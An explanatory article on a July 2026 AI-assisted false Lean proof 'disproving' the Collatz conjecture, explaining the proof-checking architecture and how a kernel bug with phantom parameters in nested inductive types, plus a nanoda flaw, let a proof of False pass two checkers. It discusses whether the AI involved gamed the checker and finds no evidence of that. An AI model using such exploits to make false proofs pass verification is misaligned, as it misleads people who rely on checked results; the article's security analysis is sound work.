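# Ramana Kumar's AI-Assisted Lean "Disproof" of the Collatz Conjecture (July 2026)

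## What is the Collatz conjecture, and how does Lean check a proof?

The Collatz conjecture is an unsolved problem in number theory about repeatedly applying a simple rule to a positive whole number. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. The conjecture, which goes back to the German mathematician Lothar Collatz in 1937, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

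In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a researcher in formal verification, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid, but it exploited a bug in the part of Lean that checks proofs, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

### The rule and the state of the problem

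Starting from 6, the rule gives 6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1, which is eight steps. After 1, the sequence repeats 4, 2, 1 forever, so reaching 1 counts as the end. Some numbers take much longer than their neighbours. Starting from 26 takes ten steps, while starting from 27 takes 111, reaching a peak of 9,232.

A counterexample would be a starting number whose sequence either enters a loop that does not contain 1 or grows without limit. Anyone could confirm a loop by arithmetic if it were short enough to calculate. Unlimited growth would need a proof, because calculating finitely many terms cannot show that a sequence never comes back down.

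Computers have found no counterexample. David Barina's *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (2025) reports that his project checked every number up to 2^71, using thousands of parallel workers on several European supercomputers. Its graphics-card algorithm was 1,335 times as fast as the project's first program. By 7 November 2026, the project had checked every number below 2075 × 2^60, or about 2.39 × 10^21, according to its web page, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*. A modern graphics card can check 2^40 numbers, roughly a trillion, in five seconds. Other researchers test single enormous numbers. The mathematician Andreas-Stephan Elsenhans describes an algorithm that can follow a starting number with a billion decimal digits on an ordinary PC.

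Any counterexample must therefore be larger than 2.39 × 10^21, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026), a newspaper column from the end of November, still lists it among problems that are easy to state and hard to prove, and opens with Paul Erdős's remark that mathematics "may not be ready for such problems."

There is partial progress, some of it with AI. ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work together on open problems, lists a September 2026 manuscript credited to Lech Mazur, with a proof checked in Lean, on how many numbers reach 1 quickly. It gives an explicit constant c > 0 such that, for every large enough X, at least cX of the numbers below X get to 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, where n is the starting number. For a starting number near a million that means about 144 steps. The theorem covers a fixed share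 of all numbers, and the conjecture is about every last one of them. (The number 27, with its 111 steps, misses the bound by a wide margin.)

### From source text to proof term

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, the checking is done by software called a proof assistant. De Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and a non-profit organisation, the Lean FRO, now develops it. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, partly because of Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof may use.

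A Lean proof starts with a formal statement of the claim. Google DeepMind's *Collatz conjecture*, an entry in a public collection of open problems written in Lean, defines a function `collatzStep` that applies the rule once. The conjecture is then that for every natural number `n` greater than 0, there is an `m` such that applying `collatzStep` `m` times, starting from `n`, gives 1. Disproving it would require proving that some positive `n` exists for which no `m` works.

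The second thing is a proof. The whole conjecture is out of reach, but the case of 6 is easy, and it passes through the same machinery:

```
theorem six_reaches_one : ∃ m, collatzStep^[m] 6 = 1 :=
  ⟨8, rfl⟩
```

The first line is the statement ("there is an `m` such that `m` steps from 6 give 1"). The second line is the proof, with 8 as the value of `m`. The term `rfl`, short for reflexivity, stands for the claim that the two sides of the equation are the same once evaluated.

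Lean first parses this text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into the much more explicit language of Lean's core logic. Here it has to work out that 8 is a natural number, what the angle brackets abbreviate, and which equation `rfl` is supposed to prove. The result is a proof term, a single expression with nothing left implicit.

The proof term goes to the kernel, which does the final check and accepts or rejects it. In Lean, a proposition is a kind of type, and a proof of the proposition is a value of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, the same sort of test that an ordinary programming language uses to reject text where a number belongs. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. In our example, this means applying the rule to 6 eight times and getting 1. With seven steps instead of eight, the sequence would stop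 at 2, the equation would become 2 = 1, and no proof term for it would pass.

People rarely write longer proofs this way. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or carry out a routine part of one. A single tactic call can produce a huge term that no human will ever read. AI has taken this much further. Hales mentions that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People can believe such a proof without reading it only because the kernel has checked it.

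### Why only the kernel needs trust

Lean is built this way so that only a small program, the kernel, has to be trusted. If a buggy tactic, a bug in the elaborator, or an AI system produces a faulty proof, the kernel receives a term of the wrong type and rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", which allows a proof assistant to search for proofs by any method as long as it produces a term that a small, separate program can check.

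Lean's kernel is a C++ program that its designers kept as small as they could. For each new theorem, it checks that the name is free, that the statement is well formed, and that the type of the proof term matches the statement. For each new data type, it checks that the definition obeys the rules of the logic. The kernel does not search for anything. It also does not analyse whether a recursive function terminates, because the elaborator must already have rewritten every recursive definition in a form that guarantees termination, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains.

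The drawback of this arrangement is that nothing else checks the kernel's work. A mistake there can lead Lean to accept a false statement as a theorem, while mistakes elsewhere only waste someone's time.

The kernel has to reject bad input on its own, because users can bypass the elaborator. The elaborator also checks types, and it stops most errors before they reach the kernel. But Lean lets users write metaprograms, which are pieces of Lean code that build terms or definitions. Tactics are the most common example. A metaprogram can also build a definition that the elaborator would have rejected and pass it straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" and argues that banning metaprograms would gain nothing, because an attacker could still bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

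If the kernel lacks a check that the elaborator performs, ordinary use will never reveal the gap, because ordinary source text never produces a term that the missing check would reject. The bug behind Kumar's theorem was of this kind.

A metaprogram can also try to skip the kernel, not just the elaborator, by adding an unchecked theorem to Lean's list of accepted results. To guard against this, Lean's developers provide `lean4checker`, which runs everything in the compiled files through the kernel again.

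### What "sorry-free" and "no extra axioms" guarantee

People who publish a Lean proof usually add that it contains no `sorry` and uses no extra axioms. Both phrases have exact meanings.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets an author state a lemma and continue with the rest of the argument before proving it. It stands for an axiom called `sorryAx`, and Lean axioms are postulated without proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, `sorryAx` "can be used to prove anything," so a proof that depends on it establishes nothing. The editor shows a tick mark beside a theorem even when a lemma further back in the argument still contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly.

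For a normal mathematical proof the list should contain at most three names:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the bare fact that a type has at least one element, one may take an element of it.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups elements together by some relation, related elements become equal.

Mathematicians routinely use the equivalents of all three. Another name that sometimes appears is `Lean.trustCompiler`, which marks a proof that relies on compiled code to speed up a calculation, a tempting option for long Collatz sequences. Accepting such a proof requires trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel.

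So a Lean proof that contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms has no gaps or hidden assumptions. This guarantee is strong, but it does not cover two things.

One thing Lean doesn't check is whether a formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind, so a human reader has to judge that. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles that statement without an error.

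The kernel itself can also contain a faulty check. `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a proof term uses, but an invalid term accepted because of such a fault need not use any, so the command's output can be the same as for a valid proof.

### Inductive types, parameters and projections

The faulty check in Lean's kernel concerned data types. Nearly every type in Lean is an inductive type, meaning that its definition specifies the constructors used to build its values. Lists are the standard example.

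```
inductive MyList (α : Type) where
  | nil
  | cons (head : α) (tail : MyList α)
```

The list type has two constructors. `nil` is the empty list, and `cons` puts one element, the head, in front of an existing list, the tail. The list 3, 10, 5 is `cons 3 (cons 10 (cons 5 nil))`. A constructor's inputs, such as `head` and `tail` for `cons`, are called its fields.

The `α` in the first line is a parameter that stands for the type of the elements, so one definition works for lists of numbers, lists of words and so on. A parameter has to stay the same throughout the definition, so the tail of a list of numbers is also a list of numbers.

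An inductive type with a single constructor can take the form of a structure, and a pair is about the simplest structure that does anything useful:

```
structure Pair (α β : Type) where
  fst : α
  snd : β
```

This one has two parameters, for the types of its two halves, and two fields. If `p` is the pair of 6 and 8 (for example, a starting number and its count of steps), then `p.fst` is 6 and `p.snd` is 8. Both `p.fst` and `p.snd` are projections, which extract one field from a structured value. In the kernel's language, a projection records the name of the structure type, the position of the field, and the value to extract it from. A checker has to make sure that these three match.

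Definitions like these are among the most delicate things a kernel handles, because each one adds new rules of reasoning, and a bad definition adds bad rules. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Inductive Types*, a new inductive type extends Lean's core logic rather than being encoded in something already there.

Suppose a type `Bad` has one constructor, `mk`, whose single field is a function that turns any value of `Bad` into a proof of False, the proposition that has no proof. Any value `b` of this type must have been built with `mk`, so it contains such a function, and applying that function to `b` itself gives a proof of False. This procedure works for every `b`, so it is itself a function that turns any value of `Bad` into a proof of False, which is what `mk` accepts. Passing it to `mk` produces an actual value of `Bad`, and applying the procedure to that value proves False without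 any assumptions.

This is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which, as Hales recounts, led to type theory. Lean's kernel rejects `Bad` because a type may not appear in that position in its own definition. Kumar's proof got past a different check, on nested inductive types. These are types that appear inside another type in their own definition, as when a tree holds a list of trees.

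### Why one proof of False is enough

In Lean, False is an inductive type with no constructors, so there is no way to build a value of it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Truth*, proving False therefore requires an inconsistency in the assumptions made so far.

A proof of False can be used to prove any statement because of how reasoning by cases works. To prove something about every list, one proves a case for each constructor, which means one for the empty list and one for a list with a head and a tail. Reasoning from a proof of False also requires a case for each constructor, but False has no constructors, so there is nothing left to prove, whatever the conclusion. Lean provides this step as `False.elim`. The manual's example postulates False as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line.

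Now let `Collatz` stand for the conjecture, and let `bug` be a proof of False that some flaw in the kernel has let through. Both of these theorems would then pass:

```
theorem collatz_true  : Collatz   := bug.elim
theorem collatz_false : ¬ Collatz := bug.elim
```

An error that lets a checker accept a proof of False is called a soundness bug. Any such bug is serious, because every statement follows from False. The Lean Language Reference's release note for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), described a flaw that could make the kernel accept False "or any other theorem," so the flaw was not specific to the Collatz conjecture. The choice of theorem does affect how easily people notice the error. Everyone knows that 2 = 5 is wrong, so a proof of it reveals the bug at once, but a false proof of an open problem is harder to notice because nobody knows the answer beforehand.

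### External checkers and Comparator

If everything depends on one program, an obvious precaution is to check the proof with a second one. Lean's core language is small enough to make this practical. A tool exports the finished proof to a plain file, and an external checker with its own implementation of the rules goes through the file from the beginning. The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reported that it could check all of Mathlib while running only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel.

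*Type Checking in Lean 4* represents the checkers as circles in a Venn diagram. Someone who runs several of them has to trust only that the region where all the circles overlap is free of soundness bugs. Two programmers working separately in different languages will both make mistakes, but hopefully not in the same place. If Lean's logic were itself inconsistent, however, every faithful checker would accept the same false proofs. A single false proof can also pass two checkers that share no mistake, by exploiting one bug in the first and an unrelated bug in the second.

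External checkers check whether a proof is valid, but they do not stop a dishonest author from proving something other than what was asked, for instance by quietly redefining a term in the statement. Comparator, which the Lean FRO built with an AI mathematics competition in mind, addresses that problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for "malicious" proofs, a category that explicitly includes AI-generated proofs no human has reviewed.

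According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator* checks a proof using two files. The person who wants the proof writes a trusted file, the Challenge, which states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies the Solution, which contains the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the Solution inside a sandbox, so that hostile code cannot tamper with the rest of the machine, and exports the result. It then checks that the two theorem statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

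The person who sets a challenge about an open conjecture may not know which answer to ask for. Comparator lets them leave the answer as a definition for the solver to fill in. But a solver could define the answer as the conjecture itself, then validly prove that the conjecture is true if and only if it is true, without settling whether it is. For such challenges, the documentation calls for an additional verifier, possibly a human.

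Comparator also depends on the sandbox being secure, the Challenge stating the right theorem, and the Lean kernel being correct. If the user turns on the optional check with nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

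## What did Ramana Kumar publish, and what part did AI play?

On 25 July 2026, Kumar put a repository named CollatzLean on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its main theorem was that some positive whole number never reaches 1 under the Collatz rule. Five days later, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, another proof assistant, wrote about it in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He first presented the refutation as sensational news, then said a few lines later that the proof was wrong. He added that he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

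### The theorem and the checks it passed

In the notation of Google DeepMind's collection, where `collatzStep` applies the rule once, a theorem to this effect looks like this:

```
theorem collatz_fails : ∃ n > 0, ∀ m, collatzStep^[m] n ≠ 1
```

In words, there is a number `n` greater than 0 that never reaches 1, however many steps `m` one takes from it. Paulson describes Kumar's theorem as the negation of the conjecture. This is equivalent, because Lean's standard axioms allow the step from "not every number reaches 1" to "some number never reaches 1".

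The proof contained no `sorry`, according to de Moura. An exploit of this kind has no need of extra axioms either. The Lean release note for the fix warns that the bug works even under Comparator, and Comparator rejects any proof that relies on an axiom outside its permitted list. (The warning is about the bug in general. Neither the note nor de Moura mentions anyone running Kumar's own repository through Comparator.)

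Lean's official kernel and a version of nanoda about a week old both accepted the proof. Someone who took the usual precautions but didn't know about the bugs would therefore have seen a theorem with no gaps, approved by two independent checkers.

The source code did have one unusual feature. Lean programmers normally write out a data type and let the elaborator process it, but Kumar's repository used a metaprogram to pass a malformed inductive type directly to the kernel. If the same type is written as ordinary source text, the elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online post in which two formal-methods specialists bet on whether a false Lean proof will fool experts.

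### Who Kumar is

Kumar has spent much of his career on how anyone can know that a proof checker is correct, the same question his repository raised. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar presented a clone of the proof assistant HOL Light and a proof that the clone is sound. The proof extends down to the machine code that the computer runs, and shows that every theorem the program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic on which HOL Light rests. Candle runs the compiler of CakeML, a programming language that Kumar helped create and whose compiler has its own proof of correctness. Abrahamsson and colleagues did all of this work in HOL4, a proof assistant from the same family as HOL Light.

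Kumar has also worked on AI safety at DeepMind. In 2020 he, Victoria Krakovna and several colleagues published an article there on "specification gaming", in which an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not its purpose. A false proof that passes the checker fits that description well.

The Collatz repository may also have had a commercial purpose. Max, one of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, says Kumar used the bug "cheekily" in the rollout of a company that uses Candle. Max does not name the company or say how he knows.

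### How a theorem can avoid naming its number

A theorem of the form above can establish that a conjecture has a counterexample without identifying one.

The simplest way to prove that a number with some property exists is to produce one, as the proof about 6 in the previous section did with 8. Mathematicians call such a number a witness. But classical logic also allows proof by contradiction, in which one assumes that no such number exists and derives something impossible.

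The decimal expansion of π is a familiar example. It never ends, so at least one of the ten digits must appear infinitely often. If each digit appeared only finitely many times, the expansion would end. This is a complete proof, but it doesn't identify the digit.

Lean accepts arguments of this sort, but a proof that "there is an `n`" only establishes that the statement is true, and a program cannot compute `n` from it. The axiom `Classical.choice` does provide a term that stands for some such number, but nobody can evaluate that term to digits. Reading the proof for the number doesn't help either, because a proof by contradiction never supplies one.

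A proof of False makes this even easier, because it gives the existence theorem in one step, without a specific number or any reasoning about the Collatz rule. It would just as easily prove that 27 never reaches 1, but anyone could refute that by working through the 111 steps from 27 to 1. Checking individual numbers can't refute the claim that some unspecified number never reaches 1, because the counterexample might be larger than any number checked.

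### What a genuine disproof would need

One kind of genuine disproof would be a loop that does not contain 1, and a single starting number would be enough to present it. Such a loop would have to be extremely long. Shalom Eliahou published the argument for this in 1993, and the basic version needs little more than multiplication. Suppose that a loop contains k odd numbers, n₁ to n_k. After each odd number n, the rule gives 3n + 1 and then halves the result until the next odd number appears. Let A be the total number of halvings in one trip round the loop. Because the trip ends where it began, all the growth and all the shrinking must cancel exactly, which gives the equation

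2^A = (3 + 1/n₁) × (3 + 1/n₂) × … × (3 + 1/n_k).

The known loop 4, 2, 1 has a single odd number, 1, and two halvings, and the equation reads 2² = 3 + 1.

Barina's project has shown that every number below about 2.39 × 10^21 reaches 1, so every member of a new loop would have to be larger than that. Each 1/n is therefore tiny, so 2^A must be only slightly larger than 3^k. Taking logarithms shows that A/k must exceed log₂ 3 (about 1.58496) by less than roughly 2 × 10^-22. The fraction with the smallest k that comes this close has k = 72,057,431,991 and A = 114,208,327,604, so a new loop must take at least 186 billion steps.

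At a billion steps a second, a computer could check even the shortest possible loop by following it all the way round in about three minutes. The check would work the same way whether a person or an AI had found the starting number.

A disproof based on a number whose sequence grows without limit would need an argument that covers every step at once. The usual tool is an invariant, a property that the starting number has, that survives each application of the rule, and that 1 lacks. A sequence that starts with such a property can never reach 1. Finding an invariant looks hard. A typical odd number leads to about two halvings before the next odd number, so on average each odd number is about 3/4 of the one before. A sequence that grows forever has to average fewer than about 1.585 halvings per odd number, and the disproof would have to show that this continues indefinitely.

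A valid disproof could also avoid naming a number, like the argument about π. For instance, it might prove that too few numbers reach 1 to account for all the whole numbers. But it would still have to contain some discovery about the Collatz rule, which other mathematicians could look for, question and try to use elsewhere. Kumar's proof contained no such discovery. It passed because of a fault in the treatment of data types, which has nothing to do with halving or tripling.

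### The Jacobian counterexample, six days earlier

When the repository appeared, people had good reason to take an AI-assisted disproof seriously. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Paulson makes the connection to Kumar's claim, asking "why not Collatz?" since language models have become quite good at finding counterexamples.

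The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that a map built from polynomials has an inverse built from polynomials whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how a map stretches space near a point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its polynomial inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

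A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a list of polynomials that other people can check directly. They calculate the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then check that the map sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two.

Mathematicians did this very quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the result had already passed verification by the time the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up the next morning. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* puts the ease of checking down to how short the counterexample was. (It left the conjecture open for maps in two variables, like the one above.)

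When the Monash article appeared, Alpöge had not made public his prompts or the model's output. This made the discovery harder to understand, but it was no reason to doubt the result, because the polynomials are a counterexample however he found them.

The Collatz theorem, by contrast, gave readers no specific number to check. Their only reason to believe it was that Lean and nanoda had accepted the proof, and a fault in those two programs removed that reason.

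### What the AI contributed

De Moura's only description of the AI's contribution is that the disproof was "produced with AI assistance". He does not name the model, quote the prompt or say who designed the construction. Those details are also missing from Lean's release note, Paulson's post and the post about the bet.

"AI-assisted" could mean several different things here. Kumar may have asked a model to disprove the Collatz conjecture, and it may have cheated by exploiting a bug in Lean. He may instead have asked it to search Lean for soundness bugs, in which case it did what he asked. Or he may have found the bug himself and used the AI as little more than a programming assistant to turn it into a finished theorem about Collatz.

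The little evidence available is against the first story. Lean's release note says that Kumar discovered the bug and does not mention AI. Lean's developers do sometimes mention AI. The Lean (2026) release note of 22 July, six days earlier, says that Patrick Hulin found a different soundness bug "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol", an OpenAI model. Max also writes that Kumar found the bug. This evidence is fairly weak, because release notes are only a few lines long and Lean's developers may have credited Kumar for publishing the exploit without asking how he got it.

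Another clue suggests that the model helped devise the exploit. De Moura reports that Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen a recent report about the bug that let his proof past the nanoda checker. Whether it had seen the report would hardly matter if Kumar had worked out this half of the exploit on his own. His remark makes most sense if the model found, or at least suggested, the way past nanoda.

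The evidence is limited to a credit line and a reported remark. It suggests a joint effort in which Kumar at least knew he was dealing with a bug in Lean and the model did some of the technical work. It does not show which of them first noticed the missing check in Lean's kernel, nor does it support citing the case as an example of an AI deceiving its user.

### Why the proof also fitted a nanoda bug

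To pass nanoda, the proof needed a separate flaw, because nanoda did perform the check that Lean's kernel lacked. Jeremy Chen had just reported one that would work. De Moura dates the nanoda fix to a week before the Lean bug was reported on 28 July, so around 21 July, about four days before Kumar posted his repository. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would probably have rejected the proof on the day it came out.

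Kumar believes this was a coincidence, though he is unsure what the model might have seen. If it did see Chen's report, it probably did so during the task, through a web search or a file it opened, because the report was only days old and developers normally train a model on text collected well before its release. De Moura does not say whether Kumar's model could search the web, or whether it had read nanoda's public repository, where it might also have found the fix. A log of the session could show what the model saw, but de Moura does not mention one.

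Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggests instead that the discoveries coincided because models strong enough to find such a bug had become available. On this view, neither discovery led to the other, and several people got the same new tools at about the same time, used them on the same few programs, and found the flaws within days of one another.

Hulin's discovery supports Breitner. It brought the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers within about a week to three, and a model helped to find at least one of them. After Kumar's proof became public, an OpenAI researcher using an AI specialised in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura does not say whether Chen also used a model.

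The strength of current models explains why so many bugs surfaced in one week more easily than it explains why Kumar's proof and Chen's report involved the same one. It explains the match only if nanoda had few usable flaws, so that any capable search was likely to find the same one. This is plausible for a small program designed to be correct, but the match would also be expected if the model had read the report. If the model found the flaw unaided, people who rely on external checkers face the risk that the same tools could find other flaws that nobody has reported. If it read the report, the danger to them is in the days between when a fix is published and when they install it.

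## How did two proof checkers come to accept a false theorem?

Lean's kernel and the week-old copy of nanoda each lacked a different check. Kumar's proof put a single badly formed expression inside the definition of a nested inductive type, where both gaps applied. Lean's kernel never type-checked the expression. Nanoda did, but its test for that kind of expression was incomplete.

### A tree that holds a list of trees

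A standard example of a nested inductive type is a tree in which each node can have any number of branches. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, uses this one:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree)
```

The only constructor, `node`, takes a list of smaller trees, and a node with an empty list is a leaf. The type is nested because its recursive definition uses `Tree` as the argument of `List` rather than as the type of a field.

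The kernel cannot simply trust such a definition, because the outer type might hide something. The type `Bad` from the first section had a field that turned any value of `Bad` into a proof of False. Here is a wrapper that could conceal the same trick:

```
structure Refuter (α : Type) where
  refute : α → False
```

`Refuter` is harmless on its own. A value of `Refuter α` is a proof that the type `α` has no values. But a type `Bad₂` whose constructor takes a `Refuter Bad₂` is `Bad` with an extra wrapper, and it would allow a proof of `False` in the same way. The kernel can detect this only by checking the definition of `Refuter`.

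It does so by making a copy of the outer type with the argument already filled in. For the tree, the result looks like this:

```
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : ListTree)
inductive ListTree where
  | nil
  | cons (head : Tree) (tail : ListTree)
end
```

The keyword `mutual` marks definitions that refer to each other. The auxiliary type `ListTree` copies the definition of `List`, with `Tree` in place of the parameter `α`. Nothing is nested any more, so the kernel can apply its usual rules for inductive types. For `Bad₂`, the copy of `Refuter` has a field whose type is explicitly `Bad₂ → False`, so the kernel rejects the definition.

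One copy may not be enough. Suppose each node held a list of pairs, each consisting of a number and a subtree. The copy of the list would have a head of type `Pair Nat Tree`, which is itself a nested use of `Tree`, so the kernel would need a copy of `Pair` as well. Carneiro (2023) said on Lean's online forum that there was no documentation, then outlined the procedure. The kernel searches the definition for outer types that have the new type among their parameters. It then searches the definitions of those outer types, and continues until it finds no more. Finally, it treats the whole collection as one mutual definition.

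The copies are temporary, and users never see them. The kernel records which copy stands for each original expression. After the check, it uses this record to replace the copies with the originals in the constructors it has just approved, so `ListTree` becomes `List Tree` again.

Few people knew this part of the kernel well. Breitner had assumed in 2024 that the elaborator did the translation and that the kernel received only the plain version. He learned otherwise by reading the kernel's source code.

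### How an argument disappeared from the copy

A copy contains only the arguments that the original type's fields mention, which is usually all of them. If someone wrote `Pair Tree 5`, with a number where the second type should be, the copy of `Pair` would have a field `snd` of type `5`, and the kernel would reject the definition because 5 is not a type.

Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of the constructors' fields mentions:

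```
structure Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  item : α
```

`Labelled` has two parameters but only one field, and the field does not use `n`. Programmers define such types on purpose. For instance, a phantom parameter like `n` can record the unit of a measurement, so that adding metres to feet is a type error even though both are stored as plain numbers.

If a tree's constructor takes a `Labelled Tree 5`, the kernel's copy of `Labelled` has a single field, `item`, of type `Tree`. The copy does not contain the 5, so a copy made from `Labelled Tree 6` would have the same field. So would a copy made from `Labelled Tree "five"`, even though that expression is not a valid type, because it has text where the number should be.

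The kernel type-checked the copy but not the expression it had replaced, a bug that Lean's developers track as issue #14576. De Moura explains that phantom parameters drop out of the auxiliary type and are therefore not type-checked.

The exploit now has a place in the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean proof checkers on a large set of valid and invalid proofs. The entry for this bug, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, describes a type `E` with a constructor that mentions `L (E w) b`. Here `E` plays the part of `Tree`, `L` the part of `Labelled`, and `b` the part of the number 5. (`E` has a parameter of its own, `w`, which is a value of a structure called `W`.) The failure went as follows:

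1. A metaprogram passed the definition of `E` to the kernel, including the expression `L (E w) b`.
2. Because `E` appeared among the arguments of `L`, the kernel made an auxiliary copy of `L`.
3. `b` filled a phantom parameter, so the copy did not contain it.
4. The kernel type-checked the copy and found nothing wrong.
5. The kernel put `L (E w) b` back into the constructor of `E`, with `b` still in it, and accepted the definition.

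The last step caused the problem because the finished type included `b`. If `b` had disappeared for good, its contents would not have mattered. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel's environment as a map from names to declarations, and the kernel checks each declaration when it enters. A kernel does not recheck an accepted definition each time a later proof uses it, so once `E` was accepted, later proofs could use it as if it were sound.

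### Reading a field from the wrong structure

An attacker could put any expression in the position of `b`, but most nonsensical expressions would not help prove False. The exploit used a projection to read a field from a value of the wrong structure.

Two small structures illustrate the principle. Suppose `W` has one field, which holds either true or false, and `C` has one field, which holds a proof of False. Anyone can build a value of `W`, but building a value of `C` is impossible because it would require a proof of False.

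The first field of an ordinary value `w` of `W` holds a true-or-false value, while the first field of a `C` is defined to be a proof of False. A correct checker rejects the instruction "read the first field of `w` as though `w` were a `C`" because `w` is not a `C`. A checker that allows it accepts the true-or-false value as a proof of False, without the author having to build a `C`.

The Arena's test uses the expression `C.0 (C.0 w)`, where `C.0` means the first field of a `C`, counting from zero. The expression applies the mismatched projection twice, and `W` and `C` are again unrelated structures. According to the Arena, a checker that skips `b` then accepts an `E` from which one can build a proof of False, named `boom`, without any axioms. One application of `False.elim` turns `boom` into the theorem that some positive number never reaches 1.

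Security specialists call this type confusion, meaning that a program handles data of one type as if it were another. The security company VulnCheck uses that label in its advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, which also describes a trick in the published exploit. To save time, the kernel caches results for expressions it has already handled, and it recognises expressions partly by their hash, a short number computed from the contents. The exploit padded two different expressions until their hashes and approximate depths matched, which defeated the caching. VulnCheck treats the collision as a way to reach the flaw, not as its cause, and the Arena likewise says that its test is for whether a checker examines the nested parameter.

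### Why ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug

When someone writes a data type as normal Lean text, the elaborator first works out the type of every part. Lean's *Elaborator framework for (mutual) inductives* says that the elaborator finishes the constructors before the definition goes to the kernel. To process `L (E w) b`, the elaborator has to check that `b` has the type `L` requires for its second argument. The mismatched projection fails that check, so the user gets an error and the definition never reaches the kernel.

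This is also why the bug could stay hidden. Every nested type that went through the elaborator reached the kernel with its phantom arguments already correct. Thomas, a metaprogrammer and one of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, concedes that it is perhaps surprising that elaboration catches an error the kernel misses.

A metaprogram can bypass the elaborator without turning off any of the kernel's checks. VulnCheck points out that the kernel accepted the malformed type through its normal checked entry point, at the highest level of checking. The exploit did not use the command that forces a value into another type, the debugging option that skips the kernel's type checks, code in another programming language, or an altered compiled file, so a reviewer who searched the project for these familiar warning signs would have found none. `lean4checker` would not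 have helped either, because it rechecks everything with the same kernel.

VulnCheck registered the bug as CVE-2026-72844 in the public catalogue of security flaws. The entry appeared on 20 August and covers every Lean version before 4.32.2, as well as one preliminary release, 4.33.0-rc1. VulnCheck rates the bug's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) reproduces the entry.

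The score may look low for an error that lets someone prove anything because the scoring system measures the danger to a computer. An attacker needs the victim to run a metaprogram, for example by building a downloaded project or importing a malicious library. The score reflects a high impact on the integrity of results and none on the secrecy of data or on whether the machine keeps working.

### An error in the program, not in the logic

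De Moura calls the fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory," which is the mathematical account of Lean's rules. Fixing a flaw in the meta-theory would require changing the logic, and some theorems already proved might then no longer be provable.

There is good evidence for de Moura's view. Lean's rules require every argument of a type, phantom or not, to have the type declared for it. `Labelled Tree "five"` breaks this rule even if a checker fails to detect it. Nanoda implements the same rules, and its author had written the check that the official kernel lacked. In the Arena's results from late November 2026, Lean's official kernel, by then at version 4.35.0 and stricter about nested types after the repair, still accepted all of Mathlib, so nothing in that library depended on the gap.

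His statement covers only this bug and is not a guarantee for nested types in general. Nobody has yet finished a machine-checked proof that Lean's rules for inductive types are consistent. De Moura says the consistency proof in Carneiro's lean4lean project does not cover them. Thomas wishes Lean had a type theory that someone could write down, instead of one defined implicitly by "whatever the kernel accepts". The rule for a phantom argument of the wrong type is clear enough without a written theory, but it is less clear in the case that the second fix dealt with.

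### Two fixes

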